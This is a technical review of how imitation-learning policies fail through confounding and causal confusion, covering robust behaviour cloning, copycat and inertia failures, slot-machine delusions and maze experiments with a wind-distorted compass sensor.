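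Worst-case training makes the same assumption. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee et al., 2024) considers demonstrations in which some situations appear too often or too rarely. In one example, a robot crosses four rooms whose cameras record at different rates, so the dataset over-represents some rooms. The expert's action in each position stays the same. A policy that keeps its errors low in the over-represented rooms may make too many in a room that the cameras under-recorded.

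Methods of this kind turn training into a contest. Let C_π(o) be the policy's average error at observation o, and d a way of distributing weight over the observations. An imaginary adversary picks the distribution that makes the policy look worst, and the learner picks the policy that does best against it:

min over π, max over d in Q, of E_d[C_π(o)]

The adversary chooses from a set of distributions, Q. If Q contains every distribution, the adversary can put all the weight on one bad observation, and the learner becomes too pessimistic. In 2023, Kishan Panaganti and colleagues introduced distributionally robust behaviour cloning (DR-BC), which allows only distributions within a fixed distance of the data. Seo and colleagues' method, DrilDICE, penalises distance from the data and also requires each state's frequency to equal the rate at which a robot following some policy would start in that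 state or move into it. This limits the adversary to distributions that some policy could produce.

### Why the compass follower survives every reweighting

Tagor and colleagues prove that none of these choices of Q matters at the junction. Their Proposition 1 covers any objective that combines the errors at individual observations with nonnegative weights, including the worst case over any set of such weights. Ordinary behaviour cloning, DR-BC and DrilDICE are all such objectives, and the compass follower is an optimal solution for each of them.

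The proof takes three steps:

1. At each observation separately, the compass follower has the lowest error of any policy, because it always takes the expert's likelier route.
2. Multiplying each error by a weight of zero or more and adding up the results preserves the order. For every weighting d, the compass follower's total is therefore no greater than any other policy's.
3. Since this holds for every d, it also holds for whichever d the adversary picks. A penalty for straying from the data depends on d and not on the policy, so it does not affect the comparison.

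At the junction, worst-case training favors the compass even more, widening the compass follower's lead over the sheltered policy from 8 percentage points to 20. On the unweighted data, the compass follower's error is 25% and the sheltered policy's is 33%. An unrestricted adversary would put all the weight on readings of 0, where the errors are 40% and 60%.

The proposition has limits that matter outside the junction. It applies to a single decision and requires every observation to appear in the data. The proof also assumes that one policy can reach the lowest error at every observation. A small network may have to accept more errors at some observations to avoid them at others, and the weights would then affect which errors it accepts. The result for DrilDICE also depends on how the error is defined. Seo and colleagues assume that the state fully determines the expert's action, but at the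 junction that action looks random to the imitator. Tagor and colleagues therefore average the error over the expert's actions at each observation before applying any weight. A version that weighted individual recorded actions would need a separate argument.

The proposition also doesn't cover weights that depend on the wind. If the engineer had logged the wind, they could give every windy demonstration a weight of 3 and every calm one a weight of 1/3. This would reproduce the deployment weather exactly, including the changed relation between the compass and the expert's route. No weighting based only on the goal side and the compass can do that.

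The example and the proposition come from supplementary material labeled as not necessarily peer reviewed, but the proof is short, and readers can recalculate every value in the reward table from the junction's probabilities. The main paper is due to appear in volume 7 of the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, according to Tagor and colleagues' pre-proceedings page.

### Which causes of shift do these methods address?

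Tagor and colleagues distinguish three causes of distribution shift in problems like this one:

- *Non-overlap*: the imitator reaches situations that the demonstrations do not cover, often through its own accumulated errors.
- *Confounding bias*: hidden variables influence the observations, the actions and the outcome together, so the action that best predicts the expert is not the action that works best.
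- *Structural change*: the environment itself works differently at deployment.

Reweighting and worst-case training over observations address non-overlap by giving more weight to situations that the robot will meet more often than the expert did. Both methods assume that the recordings show the right action for each situation, and confounding bias breaks that assumption. Seo and colleagues state the assumption as part of their problem and exclude shifts caused by changed dynamics or noisy expert actions, so the junction is no evidence against their method on the task it was designed for.

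Some newer methods address a form of structural change. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy for the worst case over a range of environment dynamics, such as drifting friction, mass or motor response. A robot that cannot sense the wind would experience stronger gusts as a similar change in how its body responds to commands. But the method varies only the states that the expert's behaviour leads to. It keeps the expert's action probabilities at each observed state fixed and measures the learner's error as its distance from them. If the expert responded to something the imitator cannot see, those recorded probabilities are the wrong target once the wind changes.

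Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, similarly train a drone for uncertain conditions. Over a ball of state distributions around each recorded path, the drone learns to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change with its position. During flight, an adaptive controller compensates for disturbances by reacting to the difference between predicted and actual motion, so it could help a robot that gusts push off course. But the training objective still treats the expert's action at each state as correct, and it cannot indicate that a sensor reading now means something else.

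Removing the compass does not fix non-overlap. In the larger maze, a cloned policy that never sees the compass still drifts away from the expert's path and fails to recover. Tagor and colleagues conclude that an engineer may need both kinds of correction, because one changes which inputs the policy uses and the other changes the states in which its errors are counted. Their preferred algorithms leave out the compass and also let the imitator practise in the environment.

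## Which confounding failures appear without any outside shift?

At the junction, the robot acts once, and its choice of route does not affect the compass reading. In most tasks, a policy acts many times, and its earlier actions affect what it observes later. Its observations can therefore differ from the expert's even if the weather, the traffic and every other outside condition match the recordings.

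Let d(E, P) be the distribution of observation histories when the expert E acts and the hidden variables follow the training distribution P(U). Held-out demonstrations come from d(E, P). Closed-loop rollouts in the same conditions come from d(π, P), because the policy π has replaced the expert. Histories in deployment come from d(π, P′), where P′(U) is the distribution of the hidden variables in deployment. The change from d(E, P) to d(π, P) is a *self-caused shift*, since the policy produces it by acting. The change from d(π, P) to d(π, P′) is an *outside shift*, and a confounder shift is one example.

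A rollout under the training P(U) includes the shift that the policy itself causes, so it can expose the resulting failures. But it includes no outside shift, so it may miss a policy that steers by the compass.

### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a simple example of a self-caused failure. Suppose an engineer trains two identical networks on the same driving recordings. Network A's input shows the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B's input is the same image with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Because a driver usually brakes for many frames in a row, the light is an excellent predictor of the next action, and network A learns to brake when the light is on.

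Both networks predict the recorded actions well. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has braked, but network A brakes only when the light is on, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. Network B had to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, so it drives well. The researchers call network A's failure *causal misidentification*, or causal confusion. The policy fails because it treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as the reason for it. A typical symptom is that the learner behaves worse when given more information.

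De Haan and colleagues ran experiments with the same design as the car thought experiment on five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. The "confounded" policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in its input or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. The "original" policy received random noise in place of that number, or the unaltered screen.

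All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the original policies' rewards approached the expert's. Some confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well, and others never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower held-out loss than the original policy but earned less reward. In the 2018 workshop version of the paper, de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, where the confounded policy did not improve with more data.

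These comparisons are convincing because the two policies differ in only one input. The driving result cited as real-world support is less tightly controlled. It comes from Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images, with and without a record of the car's recent positions. Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts the recorded actions, so lower is better.

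| Policy's inputs | Validation perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and position history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Image only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with the history predicted the expert about 16% better by perplexity, but it covered little more than half the distance of the other policy and needed more than twice as many interventions. Perplexity therefore ranked the two policies in the wrong order. The result is consistent with causal confusion but doesn't establish it as the cause, because the spreads for interventions and collisions overlap and nobody manipulated a specific cue within the history.

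De Haan and colleagues tested whether analysing recordings from MountainCar could identify the misleading input. They first measured how much information each input carries about the expert's next action. The misleading input, the previous action, carried 0.654 bits even though the expert ignored it. The two inputs the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so the misleading input ranked above one of the real causes. They then measured how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known, a standard test in causal discovery. All three figures fell below 0.03 bits, because the car's past almost completely determines its present. The test would therefore have rejected the real causes along with the misleading input. The researchers instead identified the right inputs by running candidate policies or asking the expert new questions.

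### Copying the previous action

Adding the previous action to a policy's input makes for a controlled experiment, but a policy can often infer that action from camera frames. Engineers often give a driving policy several recent frames because a single frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. Two consecutive frames also show how the policy's own car has just moved, and therefore roughly what the driver did.

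*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. The recording contains a run of "brake" actions followed by a run of "throttle" actions. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when brake changes to throttle. In a recording of 200 frames, it would correctly predict 198 of the 199 actions after the first (99.5%), but in a rollout that began with the brake on, it would never move.

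The researchers expect this copycat problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover past actions from its observations. They tested the idea on six simulated robots, hiding velocities and external forces so the policies saw only joint positions. A policy given one frame lacked information it needed. Adding a second frame let it estimate velocities, but also let it recover the previous action.

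To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a robot's next action from its previous nine actions alone. If a cloned policy has learned to copy, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's, and this was true on all six robots. For Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 on the expert's runs and 0.0011 on the clone's, a factor of about eight. For a simulated humanoid, the factor was almost 40. Policies with more predictable actions relative to the expert's also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, never left their resting position.

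The proposed remedy trains a second network, an adversary, to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns features that make this prediction difficult. Removing all information about the previous action would harm the policy, because the next action is usually similar. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action as input. Since this already gives it the information that the two actions share, training pushes the policy to discard only information about the previous action that is irrelevant to the next one.

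On Hopper, the clone trained against the adversary had more than ten times the held-out error of the plain two-frame clone (0.00948 versus 0.00089) but earned more than twice the average reward (683 versus 293). An engineer who chose between them by held-out error would have kept the policy with the lower reward. Adding a limit on how much information the policy's features could carry raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert.

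Dropping the history would not have been a good solution, because the plain two-frame policy beat the one-frame policy on five of the six robots. The adversary has limits. On the humanoid, the best offline policy earned less than 700, while the expert earned almost 5,000. The researchers also report no significant improvement yet on tasks with camera images.

### The car that stays stopped

A policy can also infer something about its past actions from an observation of a single moment. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, on one camera image and the car's current speed. A stationary car in the recordings is usually waiting at a red light, and in the great majority of cases it is still stationary in the next frame, so the policy learns to associate zero speed with no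 throttle. The car then stops too often and has difficulty starting again, which the researchers call the inertia problem.

The expert seldom stopped without a reason, so the recordings rarely show a stationary car on an empty road. A cloned policy may end up in this situation by braking unnecessarily. If it relies on the speed reading, it stays there, because each new observation shows zero speed and the policy again applies no throttle.

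Codevilla and colleagues counted an episode as an inertia failure if the policy applied no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. Among policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of episodes lost this way rose with the amount of data. In their explanation, most extra driving repeats common behaviour, so the variety of the data grows more slowly than its volume. At the junction, more recordings from the same weather had a similar effect, making the learner more likely to follow the compass.

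The researchers reduced the problem by training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This encourages the network to use visual cues, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, and to depend less on the speed reading. In dense traffic under the training conditions, the success rate rose from 28% to 42%. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, it rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart. The success rates also reflect collisions and other failures, so they do not measure how much of the improvement came from fewer cars getting stuck.

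### Is this confounding or covariate shift?

The traffic light is visible in the image in the stopped-car example, and the pedestrian is clearly visible to network A in the dashboard example. Both policies had the information they needed but relied on something else. The confounder De Haan and colleagues describe is the previous state and action, which influence everything the policy observes next. Both appear in the recordings, so they are not hidden confounders like the wind.

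Jonathan Spencer and colleagues (2021) therefore object to the causal explanation in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They argue that these failures are covariate shift made worse by feedback, because the policy relies on inputs that predict the expert well but change as soon as the policy acts. They divide imitation problems into three regimes according to what an engineer needs to solve them:

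- *Easy*: the learner's model can represent the expert's policy exactly. With enough demonstrations, behaviour cloning works.
- *Goldilocks*: the model cannot represent the expert exactly, but the demonstrations include, at least occasionally, every situation that the policy will reach. A simulator is enough to correct the policy without asking the expert anything further.
- *Hard*: the model cannot represent the expert, and the policy reaches situations that the demonstrations don't cover. The engineer needs an expert who can demonstrate what to do there.

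The objection holds for the brake light. If the light is off and a pedestrian is in the road, the right action is to brake, whether the expert or the policy has been driving. Only the frequency of that combination changes, which is covariate shift. The compass is different because a change in the wind can reverse the right action for the same reading.

This distinction affects the choice of remedy, because letting the policy practise can correct its mistakes if the right action for each observation stays the same. De Haan and colleagues found that GAIL, which lets the policy practise, earned about the same reward on Hopper with and without the previous action as an input. But GAIL needed about 1,500 practice episodes, and it did no better than chance on the Atari games.

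### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Self-caused failures can also involve a variable the policy never observes. Suppose human drivers slow down when they hear a forecast of ice, but the recordings omit the forecast. A policy that can see its recent history could learn that fast driving indicates a road without ice. This inference is reasonable for the recordings, because drivers who had heard a warning would have slowed down. When the policy drives, its speed doesn't depend on a forecast, yet the policy may still treat that speed as a sign that the road is safe.

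Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues use this example in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) and trace the problem to 2010 work by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun. Ortega and a larger group studied it further in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), where they called such errors delusions and raised the same concern about generative models, including language models.

The standard example is a row of five slot machines, or "arms". One arm, θ, is chosen uniformly at random to pay out with probability 3/4, while each of the others pays out with probability 1/4. The expert knows which arm is θ and pulls it with probability 6/10, and each of the others with probability 1/10. The imitator sees only the pulls and payouts, but it can gradually work out which arm is θ because θ stays the same throughout an episode.

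Behaviour cloning with enough data and memory learns to estimate θ from everything in the history:

p_cond(θ | history) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ₜ P(payoutₜ | pullₜ, θ) × π_E(pullₜ | θ)

The last factor treats each pull as a choice made by someone who knew θ. That is correct in the expert's recordings. In a rollout, the imitator made the pulls without knowing θ, so the correct calculation omits that factor:

p_int(θ | history) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ₜ P(payoutₜ | pullₜ, θ)

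Vuorio and colleagues call a policy based on the second formula the *interventional policy* because it treats past pulls as actions that the imitator set, in the sense of do-notation.

We can calculate the size of the error after one pull from the probabilities above. Before the pull, each arm has a 20% chance of being special.

| Result of the first pull | Estimated chance that this arm is special, counting the pull as evidence | Correct chance when the imitator chose the arm |
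|---|---|---|
| payout | 82% | 43% |
| no payout | 33% | 8% |

After a pull that pays nothing, the cloned policy's estimate that the arm is special rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall. In the expert's calculation, a pull makes an arm six times as likely to be special relative to any other arm, since 6/10 divided by 1/10 is 6. A missing payout divides that ratio by only 3, so a pull and a missing payout together double the arm's odds relative to any other arm. The policy therefore raises its estimate for a bad arm each time it pulls that arm and wins nothing.

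Both columns are correct, but for different questions. If the expert pulled an arm and won nothing, there is a one-in-three chance that the arm is special, so the cloned policy makes the best possible predictions on held-out demonstrations. When the imitator chose the pulls itself, the same history is different evidence about which arm is special, so the imitator should behave differently. This failure comes from hidden confounding and can't be described as covariate shift. It occurs even though the distribution of θ has not changed.

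Vuorio and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training a recurrent network, which can remember earlier steps, on episodes of 100 pulls. They generated new expert data for every training update to rule out overfitting. On the expert's episodes, the network's probability of choosing the best arm closely followed the first formula. When the network made its own pulls, with θ still drawn from the training distribution, it did much worse than the expert and tended to repeat its early choices.

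### When does the error matter?

The error does more harm when the expert's actions carry more information about the hidden variable than the environment's responses do. If the special arm paid out nine times in ten and the others one time in ten, a missing payout would divide the ratio by 9. This would outweigh the factor of 6 from the pull, and the estimate would fall to 14%. That is still above the correct 3%, but the policy would move away from an arm that paid nothing.

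At the other extreme, if the payouts stay as they were and the expert always pulls the special arm, a perfect clone would choose its first arm at random, infer with certainty that this arm is special, and stay with it for the rest of the episode. It would pick the special arm in one episode out of five.

Vuorio and colleagues varied the randomness of the expert and of the environment in their calculations, and found that the cloned policy matches the expert only when the expert's behaviour is noisier than the environment. The risk of failure is therefore greatest when the expert is consistent and the environment is unpredictable. They also identify a risk when the hidden variable always affects what the expert does but affects the environment only in some places. For example, a driver who has heard the forecast slows down everywhere, but the ice is noticeable only on certain stretches of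 road.

Ortega and colleagues showed that DAgger (dataset aggregation) solves the problem. It runs the imitator, asks the expert what to do in the situations the imitator reached, and adds the answers to the training data. The imitator therefore learns from histories that contain its own uninformed actions. A similar explanation applies to the difference Swamy and colleagues describe between on-policy and off-policy learners. An on-policy learner trains on histories it produced itself, while an off-policy learner sees only histories in which someone else's actions may reveal the hidden variable.

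When no expert is available to answer questions, Vuorio and colleagues propose learning to infer the hidden variable separately. The imitator explores the environment without knowing the variable, and a network learns to estimate it from how the environment responds. They then use the network to label the expert's recordings and train a policy that takes the estimate as an input.

The experiments covered three control tasks. In one, a spacecraft's left and right engine controls might be swapped. In the other two, simulated robots had to match a hidden target speed or run to a hidden goal. Ordinary cloning did much worse than a policy trained with the hidden variable visible. The new method matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third. GAIL beat ordinary cloning on the spacecraft task but did worse on both robot tasks, so the theoretical advantage of on-policy learning does not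 guarantee a good result in practice.

The method assumes that the hidden variable stays fixed throughout an episode. The researchers acknowledge that this may not hold for a car that passes through many different stretches of road. It would not hold for the changing gusts in the maze either.

### What a rollout has to include

A rollout reveals a self-caused failure only if something in the episode triggers it. The stopped-car problem would not appear on a test route where the car never has to stop, and the slot-machine error would not appear in an episode with only one pull.

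In the driving experiments, closed-loop results depended heavily on the choice of episodes. On the original CARLA benchmark, an older cloned policy completed 83% of episodes with other traffic under the training conditions. On NoCrash, a harder benchmark designed by Codevilla and colleagues, the same type of policy completed only 21% of episodes in dense traffic, again under the training conditions. Part of the difference comes from stricter scoring. NoCrash ends an episode as a failure after any serious collision, while the original benchmark counted an episode as a success if the car eventually reached its goal.

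Even a demanding set of episodes covers only the outside conditions in which the engineer runs them. Practice is limited in the same way, and Tagor and colleagues test this directly in their maze experiments by including imitators that practise in the training wind.

### Held-out error on a real robot

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* tests a physical arm that had to pick up a green ball from among two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study covers 82 checkpoints and 930 rollouts. It has four types of policy but five model lines, because one type, Diffusion Policy, was trained on both untrimmed and trimmed data. The untrimmed recordings include the idle moments before the demonstrator first moves, which the trimmed ones leave out.

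Among the five lines trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower held-out action error generally succeeded less often (rank correlation +0.90). A useful error measure would correlate negatively with success. The line with the lowest error, untrimmed Diffusion Policy, succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts, though that total appears to include models trained on fewer demonstrations.

The correlation of +0.90 is limited evidence because it comes from ranking only five lines. Of the 120 possible orderings, 5 would give a correlation at least that high, so chance alone would produce one about 4% of the time. The study also measured each policy's error over the number of steps that the policy plans at once, which ranged from 24 for Diffusion Policy to 100 for a policy called ACT. Errors grow as predictions reach further ahead, so the shorter span gave Diffusion Policy an advantage unrelated to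 skill.

One pair of lines avoids that problem, because both SmolVLA and π0.5 plan 50 steps at a time. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm never moved. When the arm started moving, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%.

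Failure to start was the most common failure in the study. It ended 96% of rollouts for Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed data and 47% for SmolVLA, but none for ACT or π0.5. Testing on held-out demonstrations could not reveal it, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Staying still could even lower the measured error, since it is the correct prediction during the idle moments at the start. After those moments were trimmed from the training data, Diffusion Policy went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Among SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm moved, lower held-out error predicted more success, with a correlation of −0.81 between error and success.

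The author compares this failure to the stopped-car problem, and the effect of trimming makes the comparison plausible. The study shows the weakness of held-out error, but it does not establish confounding, because it did not vary a hidden variable or compare policies with and without a suspect input. It is also a single-author preprint from a company, fysical.ai, and covers one task on one robot.

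At least for Diffusion Policy, some of the failures to start were a response to an outside shift in lighting. The main tests took place in ordinary room lighting, which was dimmer than the lighting in the recordings. In a separate test under brighter light, the untrimmed Diffusion Policy arm started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. SmolVLA hardly changed, starting in 36 of 50 rollouts compared with 32. Rollouts under the original lighting would therefore have underestimated how often Diffusion Policy failed to start in the dimmer room.

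## Do experiments show the gap opening only at deployment?

An experiment needs four scores to show that a confounding failure appears only at deployment. It must test two imitators, identical except that only one uses the suspect sensor, under both the training conditions and changed conditions. If the sensor causes the failure, the two should score alike under the training conditions and far apart under the changed ones. Tagor and colleagues come closest to providing all four scores.

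### Two robots, two disturbances

Tagor and colleagues added hidden disturbances to environments from OGBench, a public collection of simulated robot tasks. An ant-like robot has to cross a medium and a large maze in the wind. A humanoid robot with 21 controllable joints has its own medium and large mazes, where it has 2,000 steps to reach the goal while tremors shake the ground.

The tremors push the humanoid's torso, affect its reward and distort the reading of a ground-vibration sensor. Only the expert observes the velocity of the humanoid's centre of mass. The imitator receives the vibration reading instead. The reading is therefore a collider and a proxy signal, like the compass.

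Each expert learned in two stages, first by cloning OGBench's demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning in the disturbed maze. The imitators used behaviour cloning, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn, each in a causal version and a plain version that also received the distorted sensor's readings. Both versions used the same network design, learning rates and other settings.

The researchers trained SQIL and IQ-Learn for two million steps, and GAIL for 10,000 episodes in each ant maze and 2,000 in each humanoid maze. They used three random seeds for every task and tested the imitators for 1,000 episodes. Because computing time was limited, they tested for only 100 episodes in the large humanoid maze and trained plain SQIL there for only one million steps. The shorter training probably made little difference, because every algorithm in every task reached its best checkpoint within the first million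 steps.

### Similar returns in training, no successes after the shift

Tagor and colleagues measured the returns (total reward per episode) of GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn during training, under the expert's distribution of disturbances. The plain and causal versions of each algorithm had nearly identical learning curves. The plain version sometimes did better, because the distorted sensor still gave it useful information.

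The researchers then changed P(U). The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each imitator reached the goal, with the causal variant first and the plain one second.

| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 77.9 / 0.0 | 74.1 / 0.0 | 90.7 / 0.0 | 84.3 / 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 39.8 / 0.0 | 7.3 / 0.0 | 45.0 / 0.0 | 58.9 / 0.0 |
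| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 10.4 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 24.7 / 0.1 | 19.1 / 2.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 / 5.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 |

None of the plain imitators reached the goal in either ant maze. Zero successes in 1,000 episodes puts the true success rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The medium maze was still solvable in the new wind, since the causal variants succeeded in 74% to 91% of episodes there. Plain SQIL and IQ-Learn failed even after two million steps of practice, because they practiced in the training wind, where the compass was reliable enough to use.

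The compass follower at the junction did better, reaching the goal in 40% of its runs after the wind picked up. The ant has to make many more decisions. The expert's successful runs took about 300 steps in the medium maze and 650 in the large one. According to Tagor and colleagues, an imitator that follows the compass steers into a wall when the wind changes direction.

Removing the compass did not by itself produce a good imitator. Causal GAIL fell from 74% in the medium ant maze to 7% in the large one, and causal behaviour cloning fell from 78% to 40%. Cloning suffered from the compounding errors already described. GAIL seldom completed the large maze during practice, so it received little training signal about the later parts. Both versions of GAIL scored zero in the humanoid mazes, so those two comparisons provide no evidence about confounding.

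### How different was the deployment wind?

The description of the environments explains that the wind's influence on the compass changes between the expert's runs and the imitator's, but it does not say by how much. The scores themselves set a minimum, because a policy's success rate cannot change by more than δ, the share of the probability that the shift moves between sequences of gusts:

δ ≥ V(training) − V(deployment).

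The learning curves plot returns, so they don't show the exact success rates under the training wind. Suppose plain SQIL, whose return was close to its causal variant's, reached the goal in 75% of training episodes. It never reached the goal after the shift, so the shift would have to have moved at least 75% of the probability to different sequences of gusts. In most deployment episodes, the robot would have met a sequence that was rare during training.

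A shift that large is less extreme than it sounds. In the earlier example of 20 independent gusts, raising the chance of a west wind from 25% to 75% would move about 98% of the probability, whereas raising it to 30% moved far too little to reduce a 75% success rate to zero. The maze experiment therefore shows what happens after a large shift, but not how quickly an imitator deteriorates as the weather gradually changes.

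(The calculation assumes that the needle still responds to wind in the same way. If the researchers also changed how strongly a given gust deflects it, the sensor itself changed, and a smaller shift in P(U) could have produced the same collapse.)

### Longer episodes and a better compass

Tagor and colleagues repeated the ant experiments with time limits of 500 and 1,500 steps, generating new demonstrations and retraining every imitator. In the medium maze, the causal variants succeeded in between 64% and 91% of episodes at the original time limit and both new ones. Seven of the eight algorithm versions followed the original pattern, and plain cloning, SQIL and IQ-Learn never succeeded in more than 0.5% of episodes.

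Plain GAIL was the exception. With a limit of 1,500 steps per episode, it reached the goal in 26.5% of episodes, compared with 80.2% for its causal variant. The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that GAIL's training budget counts episodes, so longer episodes gave it more practice, while SQIL and IQ-Learn stopped at two million steps whatever the time limit. The second is that GAIL is the only on-policy learner among the plain versions, and Swamy and colleagues' theory favours on-policy learners when variables are hidden. The extra 500 steps may also have given a slow policy time to reach the goal.

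The returns give some further support to the idea that GAIL resists the problem a little better. Reward depends partly on progress, so returns can differ even between imitators that never reach the goal. Across the two ant mazes and three time limits, plain GAIL had the highest return of the plain imitators in five settings and tied for the highest in the sixth. But GAIL also practised the most in the ant mazes, which could explain its lead, and it had the lowest return in both humanoid mazes, so these results don't cleanly test either explanation.

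The results were less consistent in the large maze. With a limit of 500 steps, almost no runs succeeded, because the expert's own successful runs took 648 steps on average. When the limit rose from 1,000 to 1,500 steps, the success rate of causal IQ-Learn fell from 58.9% to 32.4% and that of causal behaviour cloning fell from 39.8% to 25.3%. Extra time cannot make a fixed policy succeed less often, so the fall must come from the retraining or the new demonstrations.

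That is a much larger swing than the published error margins suggest. In the main table, the standard errors equal √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of test episodes, so they capture chance variation among test episodes but not differences between training runs. Retraining could easily reverse Causal IQ-Learn's three-point lead over the expert in the large ant maze, but not the gap between 74% and zero in the medium maze.

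A second set of experiments varied the confounding strength, which is how far the wind diverts the needle from the ant's true heading. The main experiments used full strength, and the additional runs used 15%, 50% and 85%. At zero strength the compass would be an ordinary heading sensor, somewhat noisy but unaffected by the wind, so ignoring it would only lose information. Tagor and colleagues report that the plain imitators could still benefit from the compass at 15%.

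The same sensor can therefore be worth using in one machine and very harmful in another. An engineer can learn from the diagram that a sensor is a collider, but not whether the distortion is strong enough to matter. Varying the strength changes the compass and not the weather, so these runs do not show what happens under smaller shifts in P(U).

### The humanoid evidence is much thinner

In the humanoid mazes, the causal variants had less room to show an advantage because the expert reached the goal in only 33.8% of episodes in the medium maze and 7% in the large one. In the medium maze, the differences were still clear for SQIL and IQ-Learn. Plain SQIL succeeded once in 1,000 episodes, after 1,800 steps, while causal SQIL succeeded in nearly a quarter. For behaviour cloning, the causal variant led by five percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points that reflects only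 variation across test episodes.

The large-maze results are mostly inconclusive. Causal cloning reached the goal 8 times in 100 and plain cloning 5 times, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 points in favour of plain cloning to 10 points in favour of causal cloning. IQ-Learn's 3 successes against none could easily be chance, since two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time under an exact test. Only SQIL's difference, 8 successes against none, is unlikely to come from chance in testing (about 0.7%), but the plain version in that comparison had half the training.

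Tagor and colleagues attribute the plain humanoids' better results to the tremors, which disturb the robot's movement less than the wind disturbs the ant's. They also conclude that the choice between a causal and a plain version matters more than the choice of algorithm. This is convincing for the medium ant maze, where even the worst causal variant is 74 points ahead of every plain imitator, but it does not hold for the humanoid. Plain cloning beat causal GAIL in both humanoid mazes, and in the large one it also beat causal IQ-Learn, by only two successes.

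### What the maze comparison leaves open

The learning curves leave out plain behaviour cloning, so only two of its four scores exist. In the medium ant maze it scored zero in the new wind, but it may have scored badly in the old wind too. General compounding errors are an unlikely reason, because causal cloning scored 78%. It is harder to rule out a failure that the policy causes itself through the compass. Its own turns move the needle, so a policy that had learned to continue whatever turn the needle indicated could fail in any wind.

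The curves for the other three algorithms do show the pattern, but they plot average returns, not success rates. "Nearly identical" curves could still be a few percentage points apart, like the deficit that confounding already causes at the junction before the wind changes. The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that the gap is small in training and very large after the shift, not that it opens *only* at deployment.

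The plain and causal versions may also differ in more than the compass. The paper describes the causal versions as receiving a window of recent readings and actions, ten steps long for the ant, and the plain versions as receiving the full observation at each step, but its table of settings lists the same window for both. If the plain versions did not receive the history, they lacked something useful, because the causal versions did markedly worse in the large ant maze when the researchers cut the window to zero. (They also did worse with a window of 100 steps, except for cloning.) But missing history is not a good explanation for the collapse, because the plain versions would have lacked it in the training wind too, and they did well there.

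A more basic limitation is that the same people designed the disturbance, the sensor and the causal diagram. They built a compass that affects nothing, so leaving it out is correct by construction. They also built a task in which leaving it out does little harm, since position, joint angles and velocities give the ant enough to navigate by. A robot with no other way of sensing its heading would face a real trade-off, and its causal variant might look much worse in training. The experiments show that the failure can occur at full scale with standard algorithms and that the right diagram can prevent it, but they don't measure how often real recordings contain such a sensor.

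### Removing the cubes from the table

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from outside the group, reporting scores before and after a shift for a simulated robot with two arms. One arm has to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other. The demonstrations came from a script with access to the exact position of every object. During them, six irrelevant cubes lay on the table, always in the same colours and places. For the shifted test, the researchers removed these six cubes.

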